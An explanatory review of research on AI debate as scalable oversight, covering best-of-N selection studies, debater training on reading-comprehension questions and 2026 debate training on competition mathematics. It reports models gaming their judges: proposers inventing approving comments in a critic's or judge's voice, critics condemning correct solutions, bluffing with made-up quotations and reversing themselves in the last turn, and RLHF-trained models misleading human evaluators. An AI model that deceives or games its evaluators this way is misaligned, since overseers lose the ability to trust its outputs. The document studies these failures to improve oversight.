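A solution picked at random is right half the time. Best-of-2 on the judge's score alone lowers proposer accuracy to 6/16, or 37.5%, because solution A, which the judge scores highest, is wrong. With ten draws, A is selected 94% of the time and accuracy falls below 6%. The critiques lower every score, but they lower the scores of wrong solutions more, which raises best-of-2 accuracy to 12/16, or 75%. The average score of the selected solution falls from 0.76 to 0.44, so the proposer wins less often.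 Accuracy still rises because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed. If a solution scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 after four different critiques, the average is 0.53. Best-of-2 selection of the critic lowers the expected score to 0.37.

### What the critic and the rebuttal changed

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B.

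| Task | Selection on the judge's score alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal as well | Debate against extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy fell | Repaired the fall | Accuracy rose further | Debate better |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose further | Accuracy rose further | Debate better |
| Lean proofs | Judge hacking | Reduced it | Accuracy fell | Extra thinking better |

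The programming result is a clear case of judge hacking. As selection grew stronger, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this, even when critiques were not selected. The judge normally answered with a single word. Letting it reason first raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

The last column of the table is a control for length. Adding rounds gives the strong model more text in which to work on the problem, and that alone might explain the improvement. Arcadia Alignment therefore generated new solutions with a thinking limit equal to the length of the longest debate transcript. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean proofs.

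On Lean proofs, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so defending proofs helped flawed ones more than sound ones. The experiment doesn't show why this happened only with Lean proofs.

These results are preliminary because they come from 28 questions, ten of them programming problems. But the overall pattern held for several debater and judge models, and on a second set of 30 questions that Arcadia Alignment picked at random from those Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time.

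### Why stronger critics added no measurable gain

Adding a critic improved proposer accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques did not measurably improve it further. The same was true of rebuttals. This is surprising because, in the theory of debate, the critic's incentive to win keeps the proposer honest.

Some differences between questions are not visible in the averages. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by working out an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critics couldn't find such an input. They listed plausible flaws instead, and selecting among those made the proposer less accurate.

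One published example shows the value of a counterexample and a weakness in the judge. The program has to calculate the expected number of steps for a token moving at random along the branches of a tree to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. Two critics tested it on a tree with two branches of length one, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critic also calculated 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

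Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The first step reaches one end, and every two steps after that have an even chance of reaching the other end, which takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge rejected the solution with complete confidence. A judge that accepts such calculations without checking them might also reject correct solutions, and selection would then favour critics that make up convincing numbers.

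Critics were also at a disadvantage because the experimenters turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Without it, critics often announced flaws and then withdrew them as they worked through the problem. This gave the judge reason to doubt a critic who later found a real error.

A follow-up comment on the post offers another explanation. Taking more critiques of a solution lets the experimenters average the judge's scores, which makes them less noisy, and pick out the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critique had almost none, except on programming problems with both critiques and rebuttals.

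This affects how to read the main result, because the "unselected" critic was already an average over 50 critiques. The experiment shows that selection adds little to such an average, not that one ordinary critique is enough. According to the same comment, debate-like scoring also beat other ways of combining answers by about 20 percentage points. In the work it refers to, elaborate consensus methods had done no better than a simple majority vote. If the 20-point gain holds up, a system that now takes a vote could become more accurate without any training by having critics attack each answer and a judge score it.

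### How far selection can stand in for training

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N applies enough pressure to be informative, because it raised proposers' win rates by more than 20 points and produced judge hacking with only ten draws. It also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning produce similar curves of accuracy against reward, though reinforcement learning moves further along them. If so, developers should learn more from the direction of a trend under selection than from its size. Arcadia Alignment cautions that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

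Best-of-n selection can only choose from what the model already writes, and it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. If a model uses some trick in one argument out of 10,000, the chance of finding it among 50 samples is about 0.5%. Training can reinforce the trick after a single occurrence, making it more common in the next batch and eventually routine. A judge that seems safe under best-of-50 may therefore still have weaknesses that training would expose.

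Selection also starts again with every question. A trained proposer could learn that a certain tone or a made-up test result persuades the judge, and use it on every problem. Best-of-N might pick an argument with that feature on one question, but the model wouldn't be more likely to use it on the next. Arcadia Alignment lists this kind of general judge hacking among the things its method can't study.

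Selection can also make debate look worse than it is, because useful skills can be just as rare as tricks. Arcadia Alignment's claim that debate must succeed under selection to succeed in training therefore seems too strong. If a prompted critic almost never finds a counterexample, selection will rarely have one to choose, whereas training might teach the critic to search for one. The finding that stronger critics don't help may therefore not apply to critics that learn alongside the proposer, as those in the 2026 training experiments of Kenton and colleagues did.

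## Training debaters to win on reading comprehension

The first two teams to train debaters for scalable oversight, at Anthropic in 2023 and New York University in 2024, used models that are now superseded. Both used two-choice QuALITY questions, hid the story from the judge and assigned the debaters their sides. They could therefore measure how training the debaters affected the judge's accuracy, but not whether it made the debaters' own answers more accurate.

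### Anthropic's first attempt

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the Anthropic experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore limited each debater to one speech. The two copies of Claude 2 never saw each other's arguments, though he hoped they would still rebut the most obvious objections.

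The judge read both speeches and gave each answer a score, s_A or s_B. The debater defending A received the reward s_A − s_B, and the debater defending B received s_B − s_A, so the rewards summed to zero. Reinforcement learning then trained the same model on both speeches.

Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, on the correct answers. He used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others for testing. As a control, he also trained a judge that saw the questions but no speeches.

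| Training step | Judge who reads both speeches | Judge who reads no speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The speeches clearly helped, and the judge improved by 4.6 points. But each figure in the middle column averages over all the debaters, from weak to strong, so the improvement came from training the judge. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths using the same judge, he found no strong link between their Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy. He thought the models' limited ability was a more likely explanation than a flaw in debate, but he had no experiment to distinguish the two.

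Training made the debaters more persuasive. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, put the gain at about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 64% of debates against the original model. He interpreted the results optimistically, saying that the system as a whole became better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. That is accurate, but the system included a judge that had learned from correct answers, which supervisors won't have for the questions that matter most. Bowman listed transfer to other subjects as a next step.

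Training the judge also solved an early case of judge hacking. In a reply to a comment on his post, Radhakrishnan said that debaters facing an untrained judge had learned a stock opening for wrong answers that swayed the judge. They conceded that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then asserted that a closer look favoured the other one. Once the judge was training too, it could presumably learn that the phrase was a sign of a wrong answer.

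### Training without correct answers

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael took a different approach in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, and did not use correct answers as a training signal. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in a version that could take in a whole story. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches from the human debates of Michael and colleagues and the GPT-4-Turbo debates of Khan and colleagues. After this, it could debate well enough to improve through self-play.

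The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team fine-tuned on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. They trained it to predict the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges, about 10% of whom had picked the wrong answer. They did this because the original model was overconfident, which would have made its confidence a poor reward, and because it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

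The judge, a GPT-4-level model, was much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story. The experiment therefore tests debate training when the judge has less information than the debaters, but not when it is less capable.

Debates lasted two turns. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, and each then wrote a second speech after reading the other's opening.

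### Turning debates into training pairs

The training method needs pairs of scored speeches that defend the same answer at the same point in a debate. Arnesen and colleagues produced these pairs by branching each debate.

1. They picked one side as the target.
2. The target wrote two alternative openings and the opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the first turn.
3. In each version, the target wrote two alternative second speeches and the opponent again wrote one. This gave four complete debates.
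4. The judge read each debate and gave a probability that the target's answer was correct.
5. Each second speech took the probability from its own debate as its score. Each opening took the average from the two debates that contained it.

Suppose the judge gives the target 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that follow one opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that follow the other. The openings then score the averages, 0.7 and 0.4. The same four debates supply two pairs of second speeches, so each branched debate yields three pairs. Branching once for each side of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs. The team trained on these, generated another 7,512 with the improved model, and then went back to the starting model and trained it on both sets to produce the final model.

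### The training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the better output in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one output is better. Arnesen and colleagues modified it to use the size of the difference in the judge's confidence. For two speeches y₀ and y₁ written for the same prompt, the loss to minimise is

L = H(P, P_θ) − α log π_θ(y_w),

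where

P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁),

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))]),

and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

- r₀ and r₁ are the scores of the two speeches, and P is the target: how strongly the model should prefer y₀. The constant γ sets how sharply a difference in score becomes a preference. The team used γ = 7 for debate.
- π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model gave it. P_θ is the preference implied by how far the two speeches' probabilities have moved since training began.
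- β, set at 0.5, controls how far the model has to move to express a given preference. A larger β keeps it closer to the starting model.
- H(P, P_θ) is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ). It is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- y_w is the higher-scoring speech. The last term, with the small weight α = 0.005, rewards the model for making that speech more likely in absolute terms. Otherwise the model could match the target by making both speeches less likely, as long as the worse one fell further.

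The last term in the paper's formula is +απ_θ(y_w). Minimising it would make the better speech less likely, contrary to the purpose described in the text, so the formula above uses the usual form of the term.

With scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the target P is σ(2.1), or 0.89. To reach it, the model must increase the ratio of the better speech's probability to the worse one's by a factor of about 67 (e^(2.1/0.5) ≈ 67). Small changes per word can add up to that factor, because the probability of a speech is the product of the probabilities of its hundreds of words. If the scores were 0.52 and 0.50, the target would be 0.53 and the factor only 1.3. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs as equally certain preferences, even though a difference of 0.02 may be noise.

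In a trial with one round of training, the team compared three ways of turning the confidence into a reward: the probability itself, its logarithm and its log-odds. All three produced debaters that beat one trained with ordinary DPO. The team used the plain probability because it narrowly beat the other two.

### Better debaters, but only more convincing consultants

The team used 433 hard questions to test models saved at different points in training. The starting model won 31% of its debates against the others, and the final model won 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the final model debated a copy of itself than when the starting model did (p < 10⁻⁶).

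This gain is small, equivalent to about 17 of the 433 questions, but Radhakrishnan had looked for one and not found it. The judge stayed the same and had never trained on these debaters' speeches. As the debaters improved, accuracy also rose on harder questions, which the team defined as those where the starting model chose the wrong side when asked to pick one.

Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing. The judge sided with the starting consultant 36% of the time and with the final one about half the time. But the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

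Consultancy accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2 and the consultant's win rate is (c + w)/2, where c is how often the judge believes a consultant who is right and w is how often the judge believes one who is wrong. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, then c rose from about 54% to 68% and w from about 18% to 32%. The judge came to trust both kinds of consultant more, by the same amount, so the extra persuasiveness carried no information about the truth.

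After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, but its results varied so much that the drop is barely statistically significant. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speeches had already appeared in its first speeches.

To test whether the models had learned tricks that worked only on the judge used in training, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so debaters that did well under one judge also tended to do well under the other. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The result for debaters is good evidence that they learned something more general. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, and a person might not have found the same speeches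 convincing.

### How much did answering the opponent matter?

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two directly, and reads each side's replies to the other. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two protocols. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. The figures below are averages over all the saved models.

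| Protocol | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for the other answer, judged separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Speakers who trained as opponents and can reply | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate came from showing the judge two one-sided cases. Being able to reply accounts for at most the other two, and probably less, because the judge was just as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply. Some transcripts contain apparent rebuttals, but these had little effect on the verdicts.

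This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which relies on a debater being able to expose a lie. But it may reflect the task and the debaters more than debate itself. When a question depends on a few passages, two debaters who each quote the best evidence for their side may leave little to refute, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not be good at refutation.

The result also depends on assigning sides, which guarantees that the two consultants disagree. When consultants argue for their own solutions, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, two of them may make the same mistake and give the judge nothing to compare.

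### An opponent during training

The one-turn experiments can also isolate the effect of training against an opponent. In both one-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy, the judge reads one speech for each answer, and neither speech is written in reply to the other. The only difference is how the speakers trained. During training, the judge that determined the reward read a debater's speech beside a rival's but read a consultant's speech alone.

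At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with the debate and consultancy models. From the halfway point, they were more accurate with every saved debate model than with every saved consultancy model. These differences were significant except in comparisons with the final consultancy model.

Arnesen and colleagues think that facing an opponent makes low-effort tactics less effective. When a consultant repeats an unsupported claim, the judge has no opposing speech to compare it with. In a debate, if the next speech quotes the story at length, the same claim looks weak and earns less reward. A tactic that works equally well for true and false answers can't help the judge tell them apart, so training that discourages it should make speeches more useful. The changes in quotation fit this explanation.

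This result calls for caution because the final consultancy model was an exception and the debate and consultancy runs in the main experiment did not use identical training settings. It is still the most important finding for anyone deciding whether to add opposed rewards to an existing system. Experiments with prompted models can test whether a judge benefits from reading rebuttals, but not whether competition changes what models learn to write. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals at judging time, but did not test their value in training. In their 2026 mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training.

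### Half the training rewards false answers

The 7,512 pairs in each set covered both sides of every question, so half of them (3,756) compared two speeches for the wrong answer. From these pairs, the model learned to prefer whichever speech misled the judge more. No pair compared a speech for the right answer with one for the wrong answer, so the training never directly rewarded choosing the right answer.

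This doesn't invalidate the rise in judge accuracy, since speeches for right answers evidently improved more than speeches for wrong ones. But it leaves proposer accuracy untested. The closest measurement is how often the starting model chose the correct side, which was on 66% of questions. The judge reached 77% in debate, although nobody had trained the starting model to answer questions. The team used the model's choices only to sort questions by difficulty.

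Another experiment on two-choice QuALITY questions shows why the omission matters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let a Llama 2 7B model choose its own answer and argue for it, with no opponent. They trained it for approval, using a reward model that imitated human judgements collected by Khan and colleagues. Human evaluators then had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was correct.

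After the model was trained, the evaluators approved its answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. The study shows that training can make a model more persuasive with little gain in accuracy, even when the model is free to choose its answer. Wen and colleagues did not run a version with an opponent, so the study can't show whether debate would have prevented this.

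In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described the same gap in his team's work. The supervisor had become more accurate, but the aim was to make the models more accurate. He also raised a problem that does not arise with two-choice questions, where one answer is always right. Models that write their own answers may both be wrong, and it is unclear how a judge should then choose between them in a way that moves the model towards the truth.

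## Training debaters against a weaker judge on mathematics

The proposer-and-critic format avoids the problem Michael raised, because the judge rules on only one answer. In 2026, two teams used it to train models on competition mathematics. A weaker model decides whether to accept the proposer's solution, and its verdict rewards one player at the other's expense. A single model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge's weights stay frozen.

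During debate training, both teams used the correct answers only to measure progress. Each team also compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer.

- In the proposer-only run, the judge reads the solution without hearing from a critic. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdict replaces a person's rating.
- In the run on verified answers, a program rewards the proposer when its final answer matches the correct one.

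The teams expected the first to do worst and the second to do best. A good debate protocol should do nearly as well as the second without using the answers.

### A first run with open models

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in the standard MATH collection, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter of their two protocols, the judge ruled after one solution and one critique. In the longer one, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded once more before the judge ruled.

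Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. Both debate runs ended with accuracy between those of the proposer-only run and the run trained on verified answers, as the team had hoped. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself served as judge, the runs' accuracies no longer differed clearly. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic could help little. Elasky and colleagues found the same limit in prompted debates, where a critic helped only if it classified solutions better than the judge did.

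Judge accuracy, by contrast, dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps in the longer protocol with the Llama judge, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

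The proposer can keep improving under such a judge because its training depends on relative rewards. For each problem, the team ran eight debates and subtracted the average proposer reward from each debate's reward. A critic that lowers all eight rewards by the same amount leaves the results of this subtraction unchanged. Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct, and an accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0.

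| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Mean adjusted reward, correct | Mean adjusted reward, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early judge | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5/8 | +3/8 | −3/8 |
| Hacked judge | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1/8 | +1/8 | −1/8 |

The difference between the last two columns is a − b, the chance of accepting a correct answer minus the chance of accepting a wrong one. In this invented example it shrinks from 3/4 to 1/4 but still favours correct solutions. If the critic led the judge to reject all eight solutions, every adjusted reward would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing from that problem. A successful critic can therefore slow the proposer's learning long before it steers the proposer towards wrong solutions.

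Wells and colleagues describe their results as signs of life. The plotted runs used one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the proposer-only prompts. They also didn't test an untrained critic, so they couldn't tell which parts of the protocol helped.

### A larger experiment at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues published a larger experiment in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

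Both players reasoned privately, and the judge saw only the solution and a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge ruled on each debate eight times. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random. It generated any earlier turn once, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. It updated the model's weights only on the chosen turn, so about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and the other half trained it to criticise.

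| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Verified answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The team summarised the gain as the share of the gap between the judge-only and verified-answer results that debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than the gain, because the upper end of the gap comes from a single run. Debate would have closed 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than the other judge-based method. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

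The trend in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two extra points. In the judge-only runs, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas under debate its accuracy stayed near the peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to stop training. The 72.63% for the judge-only runs is their peak accuracy, so such a developer would probably have ended up with less.

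Slower learning is a possible confound, since it could itself postpone reward hacking. For debate, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The paper reports no judge-only run at the lower rate. But the debaters seem to have finished learning before the run ended. When the team paired proposers and critics from neighbouring points in training, the critic's steady gains ended after roughly 25% of the run and the proposer's after about 40%. Accuracy then held for the rest of the run.

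### Measuring reward hacking with a correlation

The correlation that Kenton and colleagues used to detect reward hacking is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

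A perfect judge scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The coefficient is also closely related to the proposer's incentive. If p is proposer accuracy and q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the formula becomes

MCC = (a − b) √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

So the MCC is positive exactly when a correct answer is more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one. It also falls under both kinds of judge hacking, as these invented cases show.

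| Case | p | a | b | Answers accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 93% | 69% | 0.25 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% | 45% | 0.20 |

In the judge-only runs, the MCC declined steadily as the proposer learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The MCC stayed stable for much longer in the runs with a critic.

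In the transcripts, the judge-only proposer had learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and sometimes declare the problem flawed. It also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, approving its own work. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

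In one published case, the problem concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in numerical order during the day, letter 8 has been typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so that only the set of letters remaining from 1 to 7 could vary, and answered 2⁷ = 128. It then invented remarks from a critic who could find no flaw, and the judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places among them or may already have been typed, which gives k + 2 orders for each choice of remaining letters.

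The critics that trained alongside the proposer were sometimes very good. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression and used a condition that was necessary but not sufficient for a cubic equation to have three real roots. Its answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out that this value was unattainable because the cubic had only one real root there, and the judge checked this and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

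Most runs prompted the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the proposer. The prompted critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues would probably lose their restraint too if training rewarded them for rejections.

### Keeping the critic from winning everything

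Debate alone did not prevent judge hacking. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. According to the companion post by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy collapsed as a result. The paper says judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

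The critic has a natural advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, since a solution has to be very convincing to win. But part of the critic's advantage came from bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic error, which have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

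The team limited the critic's length by stating a word limit in its prompt and subtracting a penalty proportional to any excess from its reward. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracy. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

These limits work for competition problems, where one sentence can often identify the decisive error. A flaw in a long program or research plan may take far more than 150 words to explain, so the same limit could exclude the criticism the judge most needs. The paper leaves finding less restrictive ways to balance the game as an open problem.

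### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To make the judge rely more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, and the proposer trained with only the judge quickly hacked it. Adding a critic helped keep the MCC up and improved the proposer's accuracy, and letting the proposer rebut the critic helped more on both measures. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with a critic and the normal judge.

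With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. This may explain why so many experiments with prompted debaters found that extra rounds made no difference, since their judges may also have had little left to gain. Even where the rebuttal helped, the debaters' behaviour was not encouraging. Without the rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. When the proposer could answer, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

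The team also tested whether training would correct a proposer instructed to give a convincing but wrong final answer. Its accuracy began much lower, but training brought it close to the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. With the normal judge, debate again kept the judge's verdicts more reliable than the proposer-only protocol did. With the weaker judge, the proposer recovered about as well even when the critic was also told to mislead, though the judge became less reliable.

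Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since ignoring a prompt is easier than unlearning a goal acquired in training. A later study by Brown, Kirch and colleagues also found recovery in self-play debate, but recovery was slower on the topic the misleading instructions targeted and slower still in longer debates.

### Simpler remedies and the cost of debate

Kenton and colleagues also tested two simpler changes to the judge-only protocol, and neither worked as well as debate. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem, which should make a wrong solution look worse beside a right one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than the original, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower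 and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the model's reasoning.

To find out why the critic stopped improving so early, the team ran another experiment in which they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The model could evidently recognise errors better than it could convince this judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was either too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too reluctant to change its mind. In either case, improving the judge might help debate more than improving the critic.

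Judging only the final answer makes persuasion even harder. A flawed solution can reach the right answer, so a judge who has confirmed a mistake may still have to solve the whole problem, in which case debate spares the judge much less work than it is supposed to.

Debate is also more expensive to train because it needs more steps to reach its peak, and half of each batch goes to the critic's turns. When the two roles share weights, learning one can interfere with the other, but separate models would double the memory required. At a smaller scale, Wells and colleagues estimated about $2.50 per training step for 512 of their longer debates, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Testing several protocols with a few seeds each would cost thousands of dollars, and a larger model might cost ten times as much.

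### Why the studies differ on judge hacking

Wells and colleagues saw judge hacking worsen during debate training, while Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to reduce it. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
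| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability from the start | Considerable room to improve |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens per turn, with one or two turns | 50 to 150 words, one turn |
| Last word in the main debate | Critic | Critic |
| Judge's reliability | Fell sharply in the longer debates | Stayed stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. They note that Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this led the other team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Problem difficulty could also affect the critic's strategy. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors wins one debate in twenty, and it must get correct solutions rejected to win many more. If 30% are wrong, objecting only to real errors wins far more often.

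The length of critiques probably matters at least as much as the difficulty of the problems. A limit of 768 tokens allows about 575 English words, nearly four times the longest limit in the Google DeepMind runs, and critics in the longer Qwen debates could write that much twice. When Kenton and colleagues removed their length limits, their critic also dominated, even though their problems were hard and their judge was stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. So harder problems alone do not prevent critic-driven hacking.

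The judge's ability seems to affect how fast hacking develops. Wells and colleagues saw it progress more slowly with the stronger judge, and the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment bluffed more against the weakened one. No experiment has changed the difficulty, the word limit and the judge one at a time, so their relative importance is still unknown.

The two sets of results agree more than their main claims suggest. In both, the critic learned to exploit the judge when it could, and the proposer ended up more accurate than it did with the judge alone. The results differ most in what happened when the critic dominated. Wells and colleagues found that proposer accuracy kept rising, whereas Kenton and colleagues saw it collapse. The algebra allows both outcomes, depending on whether the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. So even if the proposer was still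 improving at the last check, a developer can't assume that a hacked judge is harmless.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate training would take less compute and be easier to stabilise if the critic were left untrained. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen models as critics in preliminary experiments, but debate with these critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, using best-of-N selection instead of training, had found that an ordinary prompted critic improved proposer accuracy and that selecting stronger critiques produced no measurable further improvement.

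The two findings can both be true, because only a trained proposer carries what it learns from one problem to the next. When the critic and judge are frozen, a proposer can learn over thousands of problems which kinds of error the pair tends to miss, and produce more of them. A critic that is also being trained can start to check for those errors. Arcadia Alignment raised a similar possibility, that stronger critics might become useful only once the proposer had begun to exploit the weaker ones.

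When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer trained on verified answers earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was smaller for the proposer trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers infer that learning to convince a judge generalises more readily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge makes the same mistakes on many different problems.

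Still, "essential" is a strong word for this evidence, because the paper gives the frozen-critic result in one sentence, without figures or details of the models and prompts. The frozen critic might have failed because it was poor at persuading this judge rather than because it was frozen. And because both roles share weights, training the critic to find errors may also have made the same model a better proposer.

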